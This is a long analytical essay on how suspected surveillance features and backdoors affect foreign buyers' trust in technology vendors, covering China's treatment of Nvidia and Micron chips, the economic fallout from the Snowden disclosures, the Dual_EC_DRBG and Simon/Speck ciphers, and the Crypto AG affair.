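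This comparison has limits. The ministry that reportedly favoured the new card is not the regulator that blocked the old one, and the two may disagree. Nvidia planned to begin commercial deliveries only in early 2027, so Beijing could still reverse its position.

### The Micron precedent

On 21 May 2023, the CAC announced it had found that Micron's products had serious security problems and endangered Chinese national security. It used this finding to justify banning them from critical infrastructure. It did not publish a description of any flaw, a list of affected products or a technical report that outsiders could check.

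The circumstances suggested retaliation. The US had imposed sweeping chip controls the previous October and blacklisted YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker, in December. The CAC announced its finding on the last day of the G7 summit in Japan, where leaders had criticised China's economic pressure on other states.

Micron told investors in June 2023 that companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, and that about half of this was at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered, but would keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers. An accusation made without published evidence had in effect closed the Chinese data-centre market to Micron.

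The restriction was at least aimed at the users whom a security official would want to protect. But it is hard to explain by risk alone why the CAC treated Micron more harshly than Nvidia. An AI chip, with its powerful firmware and frequent driver updates, is a more likely means of remote sabotage than a memory chip, yet Micron received a formal ban and Nvidia only a summons and informal guidance. Banning Micron harmed China less than banning Nvidia would have, because Chinese customers could buy memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean, or increasingly from Chinese makers, but had no comparable replacement for Nvidia's chips.

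### A real worry that is also useful

Officials may well have believed what they told Nvidia and also seen advantages in saying it, as Chen's account of the CAC suggests. By raising a security complaint, a regulator can act against a named foreign company without admitting to protectionism, and can cite American lawmakers in support. China had tightened its procurement rules after the Snowden disclosures of 2013, and when Western governments excluded Huawei from their 5G networks, they likewise addressed a real concern while helping Huawei's competitors.

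On this view, fear of tracking and shutdown would affect where China uses American chips, and industrial needs would decide how many it buys. The record from 2025 and 2026 fits this fairly well. State bodies and state-funded buildings faced the strictest rules, while the limits on private companies tightened and loosened as supply changed.

Beijing also had a more straightforward security reason to worry, because Washington might stop selling it chips. In April 2025 the US government had cut off the H20 with a letter to Nvidia, which required no feature in the chip. American officials then said they wanted China to stay dependent. A month after Lutnick's interview, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to him about how to balance "the desire to keep China dependent on U.S. hardware" against limiting Chinese AI. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t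 sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Lutnick was still assuring senators that the best chips would not go to China "under any circumstance".

A government that hears this has good reason to build its own industry and ration imports until it can do without them. Its fear is sincere, but it would be just as strong if no one had ever proposed a location check. Even if Nvidia published all its firmware code and Congress voted down the Chip Security Act, Chinese officials would still have to plan for the next cut-off. A location-check mandate would give them another argument and might lead to stricter rules for government users, but it probably would not greatly change the total number of chips China buys.

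### What the buyers did

Chinese companies have kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips throughout the dispute. They ordered billions of dollars' worth of H20s before Washington blocked the chips, and workstation cards by the million when Beijing seemed ready to allow it. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators cite the head of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, as calling the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem.

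The order figures overstate demand. Nvidia had warned that it might deliver only 5–10% of the quantities requested, and customers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. If that share applied to all six million cards, Chinese buyers would receive 300,000 to 600,000, worth about $3.4–6.8 billion. Some commitments are firm, however. Tansun Technology, which is listed in Shenzhen, told the stock exchange on 13 October 2026 that it would buy 20,000 of the cards.

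The prices companies paid outside official channels are better evidence. AsiaOne reports that Chinese buyers have turned to intermediaries and indirect routes, and servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to have, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan each. Chips that have passed through several resellers are the hardest to trust, because any reseller could have altered them, and they are also the chips a location check would be designed to detect. Even public institutions were buying on a small scale. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) mentions an October 2026 university procurement notice that listed two H200s.

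Chinese commercial buyers were much less worried about hidden functions than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was, or thought they could manage the risk by keeping the chips off outside networks. They would have bought far more chips if regulators had not intervened. This does not show that the regulators were wrong. Losing its chips for a week would set one company back a week, but a government has to consider what would happen if all its largest companies lost theirs at the same time.

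## What the Snowden disclosures cost US technology vendors

David Reber warned that built-in controls would fracture trust in American technology. One large precedent is the reaction to Edward Snowden's documents about the National Security Agency (NSA), which newspapers began publishing in June 2013. Analysts' forecasts of the industry's losses within about three years ranged from $22 billion to $180 billion. Some governments dropped American suppliers, but private customers mostly kept buying, just as Chinese companies went on ordering Nvidia's chips.

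### What the documents showed about vendors

Under PRISM, the best-known programme, the NSA used legal orders to obtain foreigners' emails, chats and files from American internet companies. A 2008 law allowed this without a separate warrant for each target. Leaked slides listed Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple, among others. Early reports, including one by the legal news service Out-Law, said the NSA collected data "directly from the servers" of these companies, which the companies denied. They knew about the legal orders, even if they had never heard the name PRISM. A US oversight board explained a year later that the government sent the companies identifiers such as email addresses, and they had to hand over the matching communications.

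In other cases the NSA bypassed the companies. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2013 that the agency and its British counterpart had tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. In December *Der Spiegel* described a catalogue of NSA tools for hiding spyware in equipment from Cisco, Hewlett-Packard, Huawei and other makers. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA photograph of staff opening a Cisco box. A 2010 document described the procedure, known as interdiction, in which agents diverted a shipment of network equipment, installed a hidden beacon, resealed the packaging and sent the shipment on to the customer. Nobody has shown that Cisco took part, and its chief executive, John Chambers, protested to President Obama.

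The hardest case to classify is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make keys. The US standards agency NIST published it in 2006 with the NSA's backing. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*, outputs most of the digits of the point *s*Q, and derives its next secret number from the point *s*P. An outsider who sees the output cannot feasibly compute *s* from it.

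If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, however, that person can rebuild *s*Q from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, then multiply it by *d*. Because *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, the result reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. Nobody has published *d* or proved that the NSA kept it, but the *New York Times* reported in September 2013 that agency memos appeared to confirm that the weakness was deliberate. NIST withdrew the method the following year.

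The American company RSA Security had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used encryption toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to do so. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product, and whether it knew of the weakness when it chose the method is still in dispute.

Later events support Nvidia's argument that hostile actors will exploit a built-in weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers established that an intruder had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG with another point, presumably one whose *d* the intruder knew.

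A foreign customer could reasonably draw different conclusions about Google, Cisco and RSA. Few of the loss estimates made any such distinction.

### How ITIF arrived at $22–35 billion

The most quoted estimate came two months after the first leaks from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for policies favourable to technology companies. Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, put the loss to American cloud providers at $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. The arithmetic is simple:

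annual loss = cloud market outside the US × (US share expected before the leaks − US share expected after them).

For 2016, the low estimate is $113.9 billion × (75% − 65%), or $11.4 billion.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud market outside the US | $75.9 billion | $84.8 billion | $113.9 billion | $274.6 billion |
| US share expected without the leaks | 85% | 80% | 75% | |
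| Low estimate: share lost | 5 points | 7.5 points | 10 points | |
| Low estimate: revenue lost | $3.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $11.4 billion | $21.5 billion |
| High estimate: share lost | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | |
| High estimate: revenue lost | $3.8 billion | $8.5 billion | $22.8 billion | $35.0 billion |

The two estimates are identical for 2014, and most of the gap between them comes from 2016, the year furthest from any evidence. Each percentage point of share lost in all three years costs about $2.7 billion. If the loss had stayed at the 5 points assumed for 2014, the total would have been $13.7 billion. If the loss had been half that in the low estimate, the total would have been $10.8 billion. The formula gives a cost of zero if no share is lost, and a gain if American market share rises.

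Castro's baseline matters almost as much. He expected American firms' share of the foreign market to fall by 10 percentage points between 2014 and 2016 even without the leaks, as other countries caught up. If he had assumed a steady 85%, his projected revenue would have been about $15.6 billion higher before he subtracted any losses from the NSA disclosures. An analyst in 2016 could easily have mistaken an error in the baseline for an effect of the leaks.

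"Loss" here also means slower growth. In the low estimate of losses, foreign revenue still rises from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $74 billion in 2016, while in the high estimate it barely changes.

Castro estimated that US firms might lose 10–20% of the foreign market. He based this on a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ran for two weeks at the height of the news coverage. SC Media reported that 56% of the survey's 207 respondents outside the United States were less likely to use an American provider, 10% had cancelled a project with one, and 31% had not changed their plans.

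That is a large inference to draw from about 21 people (ten per cent of 207), and cancelling one project is not the same as taking all of one's business elsewhere. The respondents were also self-selected, since the Alliance had posted an open invitation to take part. According to Associations Now (2013), the Alliance acknowledged that its members had "a heightened sense of concern" about trust in cloud computing. Castro acknowledged that the data were "still thin", a caveat that most of those who later quoted the $35 billion figure left out.

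The survey had mostly recorded intentions, but an early count of where customers actually moved their websites showed a net gain for American hosts. According to Data Center Knowledge, the British firm Netcraft, which tracks where websites are hosted, found that 40 of the 10,000 most popular sites had left American hosts since the leaks and 47 had moved to them. Across all the sites Netcraft surveyed, the United States gained a net 270,000, and Germany was the country that sites most often left. The count was made only weeks after the leaks, too soon for a large company to move its systems, and the number of websites is a poor measure of revenue.

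### Forrester's $180 billion and the later revisions

Later in August 2013, the research firm Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* argued that the damage could reach $180 billion, a quarter of the IT services market. The estimate started with ITIF's $35 billion and added $10 billion for American customers who would avoid American providers for their overseas business. Foreign providers would lose the remaining $135 billion, most of the total, on the theory that customers would realise other governments spy too and outsource less everywhere.

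The post puts the foreign providers' loss at $100 billion, which brings the total to $145 billion. The $180 billion figure adds another $35 billion for foreign cloud providers, which the $100 billion seems to include already. It also assumes that companies would give up outsourcing over a risk of surveillance, a scenario the analyst called "probably unrealistic" because they value outsourcing too much.

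By 2015 the two organisations' estimates had moved in opposite directions. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* cut its estimate to $47 billion over three years for American cloud and outsourcing vendors. It reported that fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved data away from American partners, while more than 90% of those surveyed had increased their use of encryption because of the leak. Forrester presented this as proof that earlier forecasts were overblown. The $47 billion figure is still higher than ITIF's high estimate, though it covers outsourcing as well as cloud services.

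ITIF raised its own estimate, but listed companies that had lost business rather than calculating a new figure. Castro and McQuinn (2015) wrote in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* that the cost would "likely far exceed" $35 billion because the leaks had hurt the whole technology industry, not just cloud providers. Castro told Fortune (2015) that he and McQuinn could not cap the figure because there was "no end in sight" to the losses.

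Some of the examples Castro and McQuinn list are persuasive. Foreign customers fell from 60% of the web host ServInt's business to nearly 30%, and Birst, which sold business software, had to find a European partner because European companies did not want their data in North America. Other examples are weak. Castro and McQuinn mention Salesforce's $124 million loss in the quarter after the leaks, but Salesforce's revenue grew by about a third in that quarter, and the company had recently paid $2.5 billion for another firm. They also count France's €150 million investment in two domestic cloud companies, Numergy and Cloudwatt, as a response to American surveillance, but both companies were founded in 2012, the year before the leaks.

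### Cisco and IBM in China

Cisco's results for the quarter to 26 October 2013 are the standard example of a vendor losing business over the NSA's conduct. Orders fell 30% from a year earlier in Russia, 25% in Brazil, and 18% each in Mexico, India and China, according to TahawulTech's *Cisco issues grim forecast after falling short in emerging markets*. When analysts asked about surveillance, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, said he did not consider it "the major factor across all of emerging markets" but thought it was a factor in China. His head of sales said the issue was having no material impact, though it was making customers stop and rethink. Castro and McQuinn quote only the remark about China and present it as Chambers's explanation for Cisco's steep falls.

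The country figures do not isolate an NSA effect. Orders in China fell by the same percentage as orders in India and Mexico, where there was no comparable campaign against American equipment. Mexico is an imperfect comparison, because *Der Spiegel* had just reported that the NSA had hacked a Mexican president's email. But the executives also blamed economic uncertainty and a changeover between product generations. The dates also cast some doubt on Castro and McQuinn's claim that Cisco lost sales because of reports that the NSA had planted tools in its routers, since *Der Spiegel*'s catalogue appeared two months after the quarter ended and the photograph of the Cisco box more than six months after.

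In a later quarter, Cisco's problem looks more specific to China. Business Insider's *Everything Cisco Is Saying About Emerging Markets Is Depressing* reported a 23% fall there, while the decline in Brazil had eased to 13%. But the NSA disclosures may not have caused the fall in China. In October 2012 a US congressional committee had urged American companies not to buy from Huawei, Cisco's main Chinese rival, and Fortune (2013) noted speculation that Beijing was retaliating.

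IBM's revenue in China fell by 22% in the third quarter of 2013, and its hardware revenue there fell by about 40%. IBM's chief financial officer, Mark Loughridge, attributed about half of the shortfall in emerging markets to the company's own execution and the other half to a pause in spending by Chinese state companies and public bodies while Beijing prepared a new economic plan (*Q3 FY2013 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). Lower hardware sales in China accounted for 1.2 percentage points, or roughly $300 million, of the decline in IBM's worldwide revenue.

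Loughridge had reason to prefer an explanation that made the problem seem temporary, and a state buyer told to avoid American servers might well have used the plan as an excuse for delay. Fortune (2014) took that view, writing that China had punished American hardware companies under the cover of "state security". But Chinese companies had already been leaving IBM for other reasons. Alibaba had spent years replacing expensive foreign systems with cheaper ones it could run itself, and it retired its last IBM minicomputer in May 2013, the month before the leaks.

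### Government contracts

Brazil's choice of a fighter jet is the clearest case of the leaks changing a purchase, though it is the least relevant to distrust of a product. Firstpost's *How NSA spying cost Boeing a multibillion-dollar jet contract* (2013), a Reuters reconstruction, reports that President Dilma Rousseff was close to choosing Boeing after meeting Vice President Joe Biden on 31 May 2013. Snowden's documents then showed that the NSA had spied on her communications and on the state oil company Petrobras. She cancelled a state visit to Washington in September, and in December she gave the $4.5 billion contract to Sweden's Saab. Brazilian officials told Reuters that the revelations were the deciding factor.

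The defence minister said Brazil chose the jet for its performance, cost and technology transfer. In *Brazil chooses Swedish fighter jet in $4.5B deal (Update)* (2013), an Associated Press report, the political risk consultant Alexandre Barros argued that Saab was always going to win. Brazil's air force had preferred the Swedish jet in an assessment leaked in 2010, and many officials were wary of the obligations that come with American arms. The two accounts are compatible if Rousseff herself preferred Boeing until the NSA affair, which then left the air force's favourite in front. Nothing suggests that anyone in Brasília feared a backdoor in the aircraft. Rousseff was punishing the US government through an American company, so no security feature or assurance from Boeing could have helped.

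Germany's decision to drop Verizon, the American telecoms company, is much closer to the dispute over AI chips. Verizon had carried communications between ministries in Berlin and Bonn since 2010. In June 2014 the interior ministry announced that it would end the arrangement. Its spokesman, Tobias Plate, explained the decision by citing indications that Verizon was "legally required to provide certain things to the NSA" (Capacity Media, *German government cancels Verizon contract*). He declined to say whether Germany had evidence that Verizon had passed on data from the network (Benton Institute, *Germany Favors Deutsche Telekom to Replace Ousted Verizon*, 2014).

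Verizon therefore lost the contract over what US law could make it do. Plate added that Germany wanted "technological sovereignty" and preferred to work with German companies, so industrial policy also played some part. The commercial penalty was limited, because the government used an option to end the contract in 2015 (some outlets wrongly reported an early cancellation) and Deutsche Telekom, the replacement, already handled the most sensitive traffic.

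At first sight, the evidence from Chinese procurement looks strongest. Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015) describes a February 2015 Reuters comparison of the lists of products approved for purchase by China's central ministries. Cisco had 60 products on the list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Apple, the software maker Citrix and Intel's security business McAfee had also disappeared. The number of foreign brands fell by a third, while more than 2,000 products, nearly all Chinese, joined the list.

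The list mattered less than these numbers make it seem. Republikein's *China drops leading tech brands for certain state purchases*, a fuller version of the Reuters report, explains that the list covered direct orders of up to 500,000 yuan, then about $80,000, and that ministries could buy anything else by competitive tender. The list did not bind local governments, state-owned companies or the military. Castro and McQuinn, by contrast, write that Chinese government bodies could buy only what was on it. Cisco told Fortune (2015) that it could still sell to Chinese governments, and Intel said that McAfee had not applied to be on that year's list.

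Fewer than half of the foreign brands with security-related products stayed on the list, a smaller share than for foreign brands as a whole. This favours the security explanation, since officials worried about spying would probably remove such brands, but a government trying to build up its own security companies would have made the same cuts. The comparison cannot settle the matter, because it starts in 2012 and some of the removals may have come before the leaks. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Reuters that the Snowden affair had become a real concern for China's top leaders. An executive at a Western technology firm called the concern a pretext.

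### American cloud sales in Europe

Any effect on private customers is easier to see in Europe, where governments mostly left companies free to choose their suppliers. The market researcher IDC found that the combined revenue of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM from cloud infrastructure in Western Europe grew to more than $2 billion in the years after the leaks, about two and a half times what it had been. CIO reports that their share of the market rose by a third, to 40% in 2015. Western European firms' revenue grew by 86% over the same period, according to a newspaper article reposted by Low (2016).

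Castro had expected American firms to lose foreign market share even without the leaks, but IDC found that they gained share in the Western European market for rented computing and storage, which was worth about $5 billion in 2015. Castro's forecast covered many more kinds of cloud service in every country outside the United States, so American firms could still have lost share in other services or countries.

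They might also have gained more without the Snowden disclosures. Carsten Casper, a Gartner analyst who advised American providers in Europe, told CIO that the cloud "would have taken off stronger" there without the privacy worries, which he traced to the USA Patriot Act of 2001. He gave no figure. If distrust lowered the four companies' share of the market IDC measured by 5 percentage points, they lost about $250 million in 2015, a substantial sum but a small fraction of the forecasts.

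Distrust changed what customers asked for. Amazon won the Italian energy company Enel as a customer by promising to keep its data in Germany, and Microsoft had Deutsche Telekom operate a German data centre on its behalf. The leaks therefore also raised vendors' spending on contracts they kept, a cost that a count of lost sales does not include.

There was no large shift to European providers later, either. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that their share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, then stayed about the same. Castro had already noted that European governments could obtain data too, and that German law let intelligence officials monitor telecommunications without a court order. This was one reason why leaving an American provider might not seem worth the trouble. The American firms also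 had far more money to spend on data centres than their European rivals.

### What investors thought

The effect of the leaks is hard to isolate in quarterly sales figures, which also reflect everything else that happened in the quarter. Share prices react within hours, so an economist can compare them just before and just after a revelation. Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015), in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, made this comparison for 27 cases between June 2013 and March 2014 in which newspapers linked a company to the NSA or its partners. For each company, they used the previous 150 trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market, then subtracted the expected return from the actual return.

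By the end of the day the news broke, the shares had lost an average of 0.52% relative to expectations, or about $500 million for a company worth $100 billion. A day later the loss was 0.40%, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

Even this modest result is less certain than it looks. The 27 cases fall on only 12 dates, with six companies on 30 December 2013 alone, so they provide much less independent evidence than 27 separate events would. The sample also mixes American vendors with victims of spying, such as Petrobras and the Belgian operator Belgacom, and includes Huawei, which has no publicly traded shares. A three-day window also cannot capture customers who leave over several years. At most, the study shows that investors reading the news did not expect these companies' foreign business to come close to collapsing.

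### The end of Safe Harbor

The leaks also led to the end of a legal arrangement that American vendors relied on. Since 2000, the Safe Harbor agreement had let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. In June 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook could not protect his data from PRISM. The case reached the European Union's highest court, which struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, when more than 4,000 companies were using it.

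The disclosures' effect is much easier to trace here than in the sales figures, because Schrems based his complaint on Snowden's documents. The court objected that US national security law overrode the privacy principles and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge American access to their data. It did not find that Facebook had done anything wrong.

The end of Safe Harbor did not cut Europeans off from many major internet services, as Castro and McQuinn had warned a few months earlier that it would. Companies switched to standard contracts approved by the European Commission, and a replacement agreement, Privacy Shield, opened in 2016. The same court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, again because of American surveillance law. Vendors faced years of legal work and uncertainty, which would have been hardest on small companies without large legal departments.

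### Simon and Speck

The disclosures also made it harder for the NSA to get its own encryption methods adopted as international standards. In June 2013, the month of the first leaks, the agency published two methods, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power. It then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Delegates from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted. Some cited Dual_EC_DRBG, an earlier NSA design that the agency had also recommended to the world.

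The NSA withdrew the weaker versions of its Simon and Speck ciphers in 2017, but in April 2018 the ISO group responsible for encryption standards rejected the rest. The ciphers were public, simple and fast. No one had shown that they contained a backdoor, and academic researchers who had spent several years attacking them had found no practical way to break the full versions. Critics complained that the NSA had not properly explained its design choices, though a limited explanation might have been enough from an agency with a better reputation.

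A different ISO committee did include both ciphers in standards for radio tags that same year. Still, the episode shows that a good design can be rejected because of who made it, even when anyone can inspect it. Publishing the code of a location check may therefore not be enough to win over foreign buyers.

### Secret programmes and a public mandate

A location-check mandate would be less alarming than the NSA programmes in some ways. PRISM gave the agency people's emails, and interdiction could give it a way into a customer's network, while a ping check gives its operator an approximate location. Foreign customers also discovered in 2013 that they had been relying on false assumptions for years, whereas a buyer in 2027 could read the Chip Security Act before ordering and negotiate for inspections instead of software.

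A public mandate, however, would take away the vendors' best defence, which was that they were victims too. Cisco could say that the NSA had tampered with its equipment without its knowledge, and Google could encrypt the links the agency had tapped and present itself as being on its customers' side. Nvidia could not make the same claim under a mandate, because it would have to provide the check or arrange for it.

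Verizon's lost contract and the Safe Harbor ruling are the most useful precedents, because German officials and European judges acted on what US law allowed the government to demand from American companies, not on a hidden function. The Chip Security Act would create a new but much narrower legal duty of that kind, and a foreign ministry could object to it without suspecting Nvidia of lying. If the pattern of 2014 holds, sales to governments and operators of sensitive networks would be at risk first.

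ITIF's $35 billion estimate is a poor guide to the size of the losses. It relied on a guess about cloud customers, who stayed with US providers more than their survey answers had suggested, partly because the alternatives were worse. When Chinese ministries stopped ordering Cisco's routers, Huawei could supply them immediately, but a Malaysian data-centre company that objects to a location check in 2027 may find that Huawei has no AI chips to spare.

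## What Crypto AG's customers did when they grew suspicious

Governments that suspected their Crypto AG cipher machines could keep a supplier they doubted or pay to replace it with one that might be no better. A buyer of AI chips who dislikes a location check faces much the same choice. Some governments left Crypto AG, but others stayed, including Iran, which arrested the company's salesman and then ordered more machines.

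Crypto AG, based near Zug in Switzerland, sold machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a *Washington Post* investigation with the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF, revealed that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly bought the company in 1970. Its main source was a 96-page internal CIA history completed in 2004. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) also obtained the history, and its inquiry report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found no reason to doubt that the document was genuine, although some details about Switzerland were wrong. Most of what is known about the customers' reactions comes from this history, whose writers were describing what they saw as their own agency's triumph.

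### How the agencies weakened the machines

The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had worked with American intelligence since 1951, when he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought him out for about $5.75 million, which they split equally. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018.

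An electronic cipher machine uses a secret key to generate a long stream of characters that look random, then adds the stream to the message one character at a time. The receiving machine uses the same key to generate the same stream and subtract it. This is secure only if an outsider cannot predict the stream and it does not repeat. In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an analyst at the NSA, realised that a circuit could appear to produce endless random characters while repeating often enough for the agency's computers to exploit.

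In simplified form, suppose that a machine encrypts two messages, M₁ and M₂, with the same stretch of stream, S. An eavesdropper who has both encrypted texts can subtract one from the other:

(M₁ + S) − (M₂ + S) = M₁ − M₂.

The stream cancels out, leaving the difference between two unencrypted messages. A codebreaker can recover both by guessing likely words. The customer notices nothing, because the messages still arrive and decrypt correctly.

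The NSA designed all the inner workings of the H-460, which Crypto AG launched in 1967. The company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else. According to the BND's account, the owners later required that the weaknesses be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and look like mistakes if anyone found them. The agencies still had to intercept the messages, but the weakened machines could reduce months of codebreaking to seconds.

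More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The files that Miller saw name at least 62 customers, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several NATO members. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected its ties to the West. They also did not need a foreign supplier, because in the early 1950s both already had cipher systems that American codebreakers found almost impenetrable.

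### A Swiss company

Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from a neutral country. GPDel concluded that this image helps Swiss companies abroad and makes them attractive cover for foreign intelligence services. Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service learned in 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. It then set out to break their encryption, later with American consent, without telling the responsible ministers.

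The direct commercial damage therefore fell on Swiss suppliers, and any claim that American vendors lost sales over Crypto AG needs separate evidence. Huitema (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, a mailing-list message that took its title from the *Post* article, argued that the case was "hardly an indictment of the US industry". He concluded instead that buying from a neutral country does not guarantee protection from the CIA. He was right about the ownership, but one American company did take part in the operation. Miller reports that the United States brought in Motorola to fix faulty products and told Crypto AG's chief executive that this was for American intelligence. He does not mention any customer who left Motorola as a result.

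### Early suspicions in Argentina and Iran

In 1982 Argentina became convinced that its Crypto AG equipment had helped British forces in the Falklands War. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who secretly worked with the agencies, to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an outdated voice scrambler but that their main cipher machine was "unbreakable", and they kept buying from the company.

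Iran had a good clue four years later that Crypto AG's machines weren't secure. After the 1986 bombing of a Berlin discotheque, President Reagan described messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin so precisely that he had evidently seen them decrypted. Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto AG machines. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, the company's salesman, at length that year, but Iran didn't act on its suspicions for another six years.

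A Swiss investigation shows how hard it was to settle such doubts. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The army's signals office wanted to examine a suspect machine, but only got access to one, belonging to a neighbouring state, in 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuitry did not match the user manual. Most customers had less to work with than the Swiss, who had an insider's tip, a machine and their own cryptographers.

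### The arrest of Hans Bühler and the *Baltimore Sun* series

Iran arrested Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Crypto AG paid $1 million for his release, which the BND secretly provided. Bühler had not known he was selling rigged machines, but he came home suspecting that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did. He began talking to journalists, and in 1994 he appeared on Swiss television alongside a disguised former engineer.

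In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* added evidence of American involvement. It reported that NSA officials had visited Crypto AG in the mid-1970s posing as consultants from a front company, but gave their real names, which an employee wrote down. In 1996 *Der Spiegel* published a former employee's account of having to clear his designs with the BND's cipher office.

At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts during these years. Miller names five of them but does not say which reacted to the arrest and which to the press reports.

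| Government | Reason for suspicion | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | The company's ties to the West | Never bought |
| Argentina | The Falklands War, then the publicity of the 1990s | Kept buying after 1982, but cancelled or suspended its contracts in the 1990s |
| Saudi Arabia, Italy, Egypt and Indonesia | The publicity of the 1990s | Cancelled or suspended their contracts |
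| Iran | Reagan's speech in 1986 | Arrested Bühler in 1992, then resumed buying almost immediately |

The six were a small share of the 62 known customers, but they included some of the largest. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Italy and Indonesia had been Crypto AG's four largest customers in 1981. If they were still buying on a similar scale, the company lost much of its business within a few years. Iran is the only customer Miller reports as having come back, and he does not say whether the suspensions became permanent.

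According to the CIA history, Crypto AG would have gone out of business by the mid-1990s without American government money. Suspicion was only one cause of its financial trouble. The company had already lost money in several years of the 1980s, and buyers were moving from special machines to encryption software. Its survival is also a misleading guide to what the market would tolerate, because an unsubsidized company with the same losses might have closed.

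### Why many customers stayed

The reports of the 1990s were accurate in outline, but a customer could reasonably doubt them. Crypto AG's chief executive, Michael Grupe, denied on Swiss television what he knew was true, and according to the CIA history, he may have saved the operation. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a mailing-list summary of the newspaper's next article, quotes the company's written response to the *Sun*. The company called the allegations "pure invention" and "old hearsay" and hinted that they were a ploy to harass it.

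The Swiss authorities unintentionally helped Crypto AG. In 1994 the federal police questioned Bühler again, along with 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police also asked Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, which had known who the owners were since the previous autumn but replied that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. The police ended their inquiries in 1995 without identifying the owners. In 1997, at Crypto AG's request, they sent it a letter summarising the inconclusive result. The company could have shown this letter to worried customers, though GPDel does not say whether it did.

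Switching to a competitor might not have helped either. Der Spiegel reported that the BND discussed in 1970 how to get the Swedish company Ericsson to give up its cipher business. Crypto AG and its owners bribed officials and spread rumours about rivals. After 1993, according to former officials, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third, so a government that left Crypto AG in the 1990s could have bought new equipment that the CIA could also read. A fact sheet given to GPDel in 2007 stated that many manufacturers deliberately weakened machines for certain customers and that American and allied intelligence agencies were behind this.

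Switching was also expensive. Both ends of a link need compatible machines, so a foreign ministry could not easily replace the equipment in one embassy without changing it at headquarters and in other embassies. Miller attributes much of the CIA's later success to inertia, particularly in poorer countries that never got around to unplugging their old machines.

Some governments may also have trusted the machines because other governments kept using them. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018, reasoned this way. He had dismissed the allegations as "just rumors" and assumed that the governments still under contract had tested the machines thoroughly and would have left if they had found a problem. But their decision to stay was weak evidence of security if none of them could find the flaw.

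### After confirmation in 2020

By the time Miller's article appeared in February 2020, Crypto AG had been split up. CyOne Security sold only to the Swiss government, and Linde's Crypto International had the brand and the foreign customers. A third company, TCG Legacy, also held export licences.

On 20 December 2019, before the story broke, the Swiss economics ministry had all five of the successors' general export licences revoked. (Miller's article dates the revocation to February, but GPDel worked from the official files.) The companies could still apply to export individual shipments. In March 2020 police seized nearly 400 devices. In June the government postponed a decision on 15 applications, 13 of them from Crypto International, until a criminal investigation was over. That summer Crypto International announced that it would lay off most of its staff in Switzerland.

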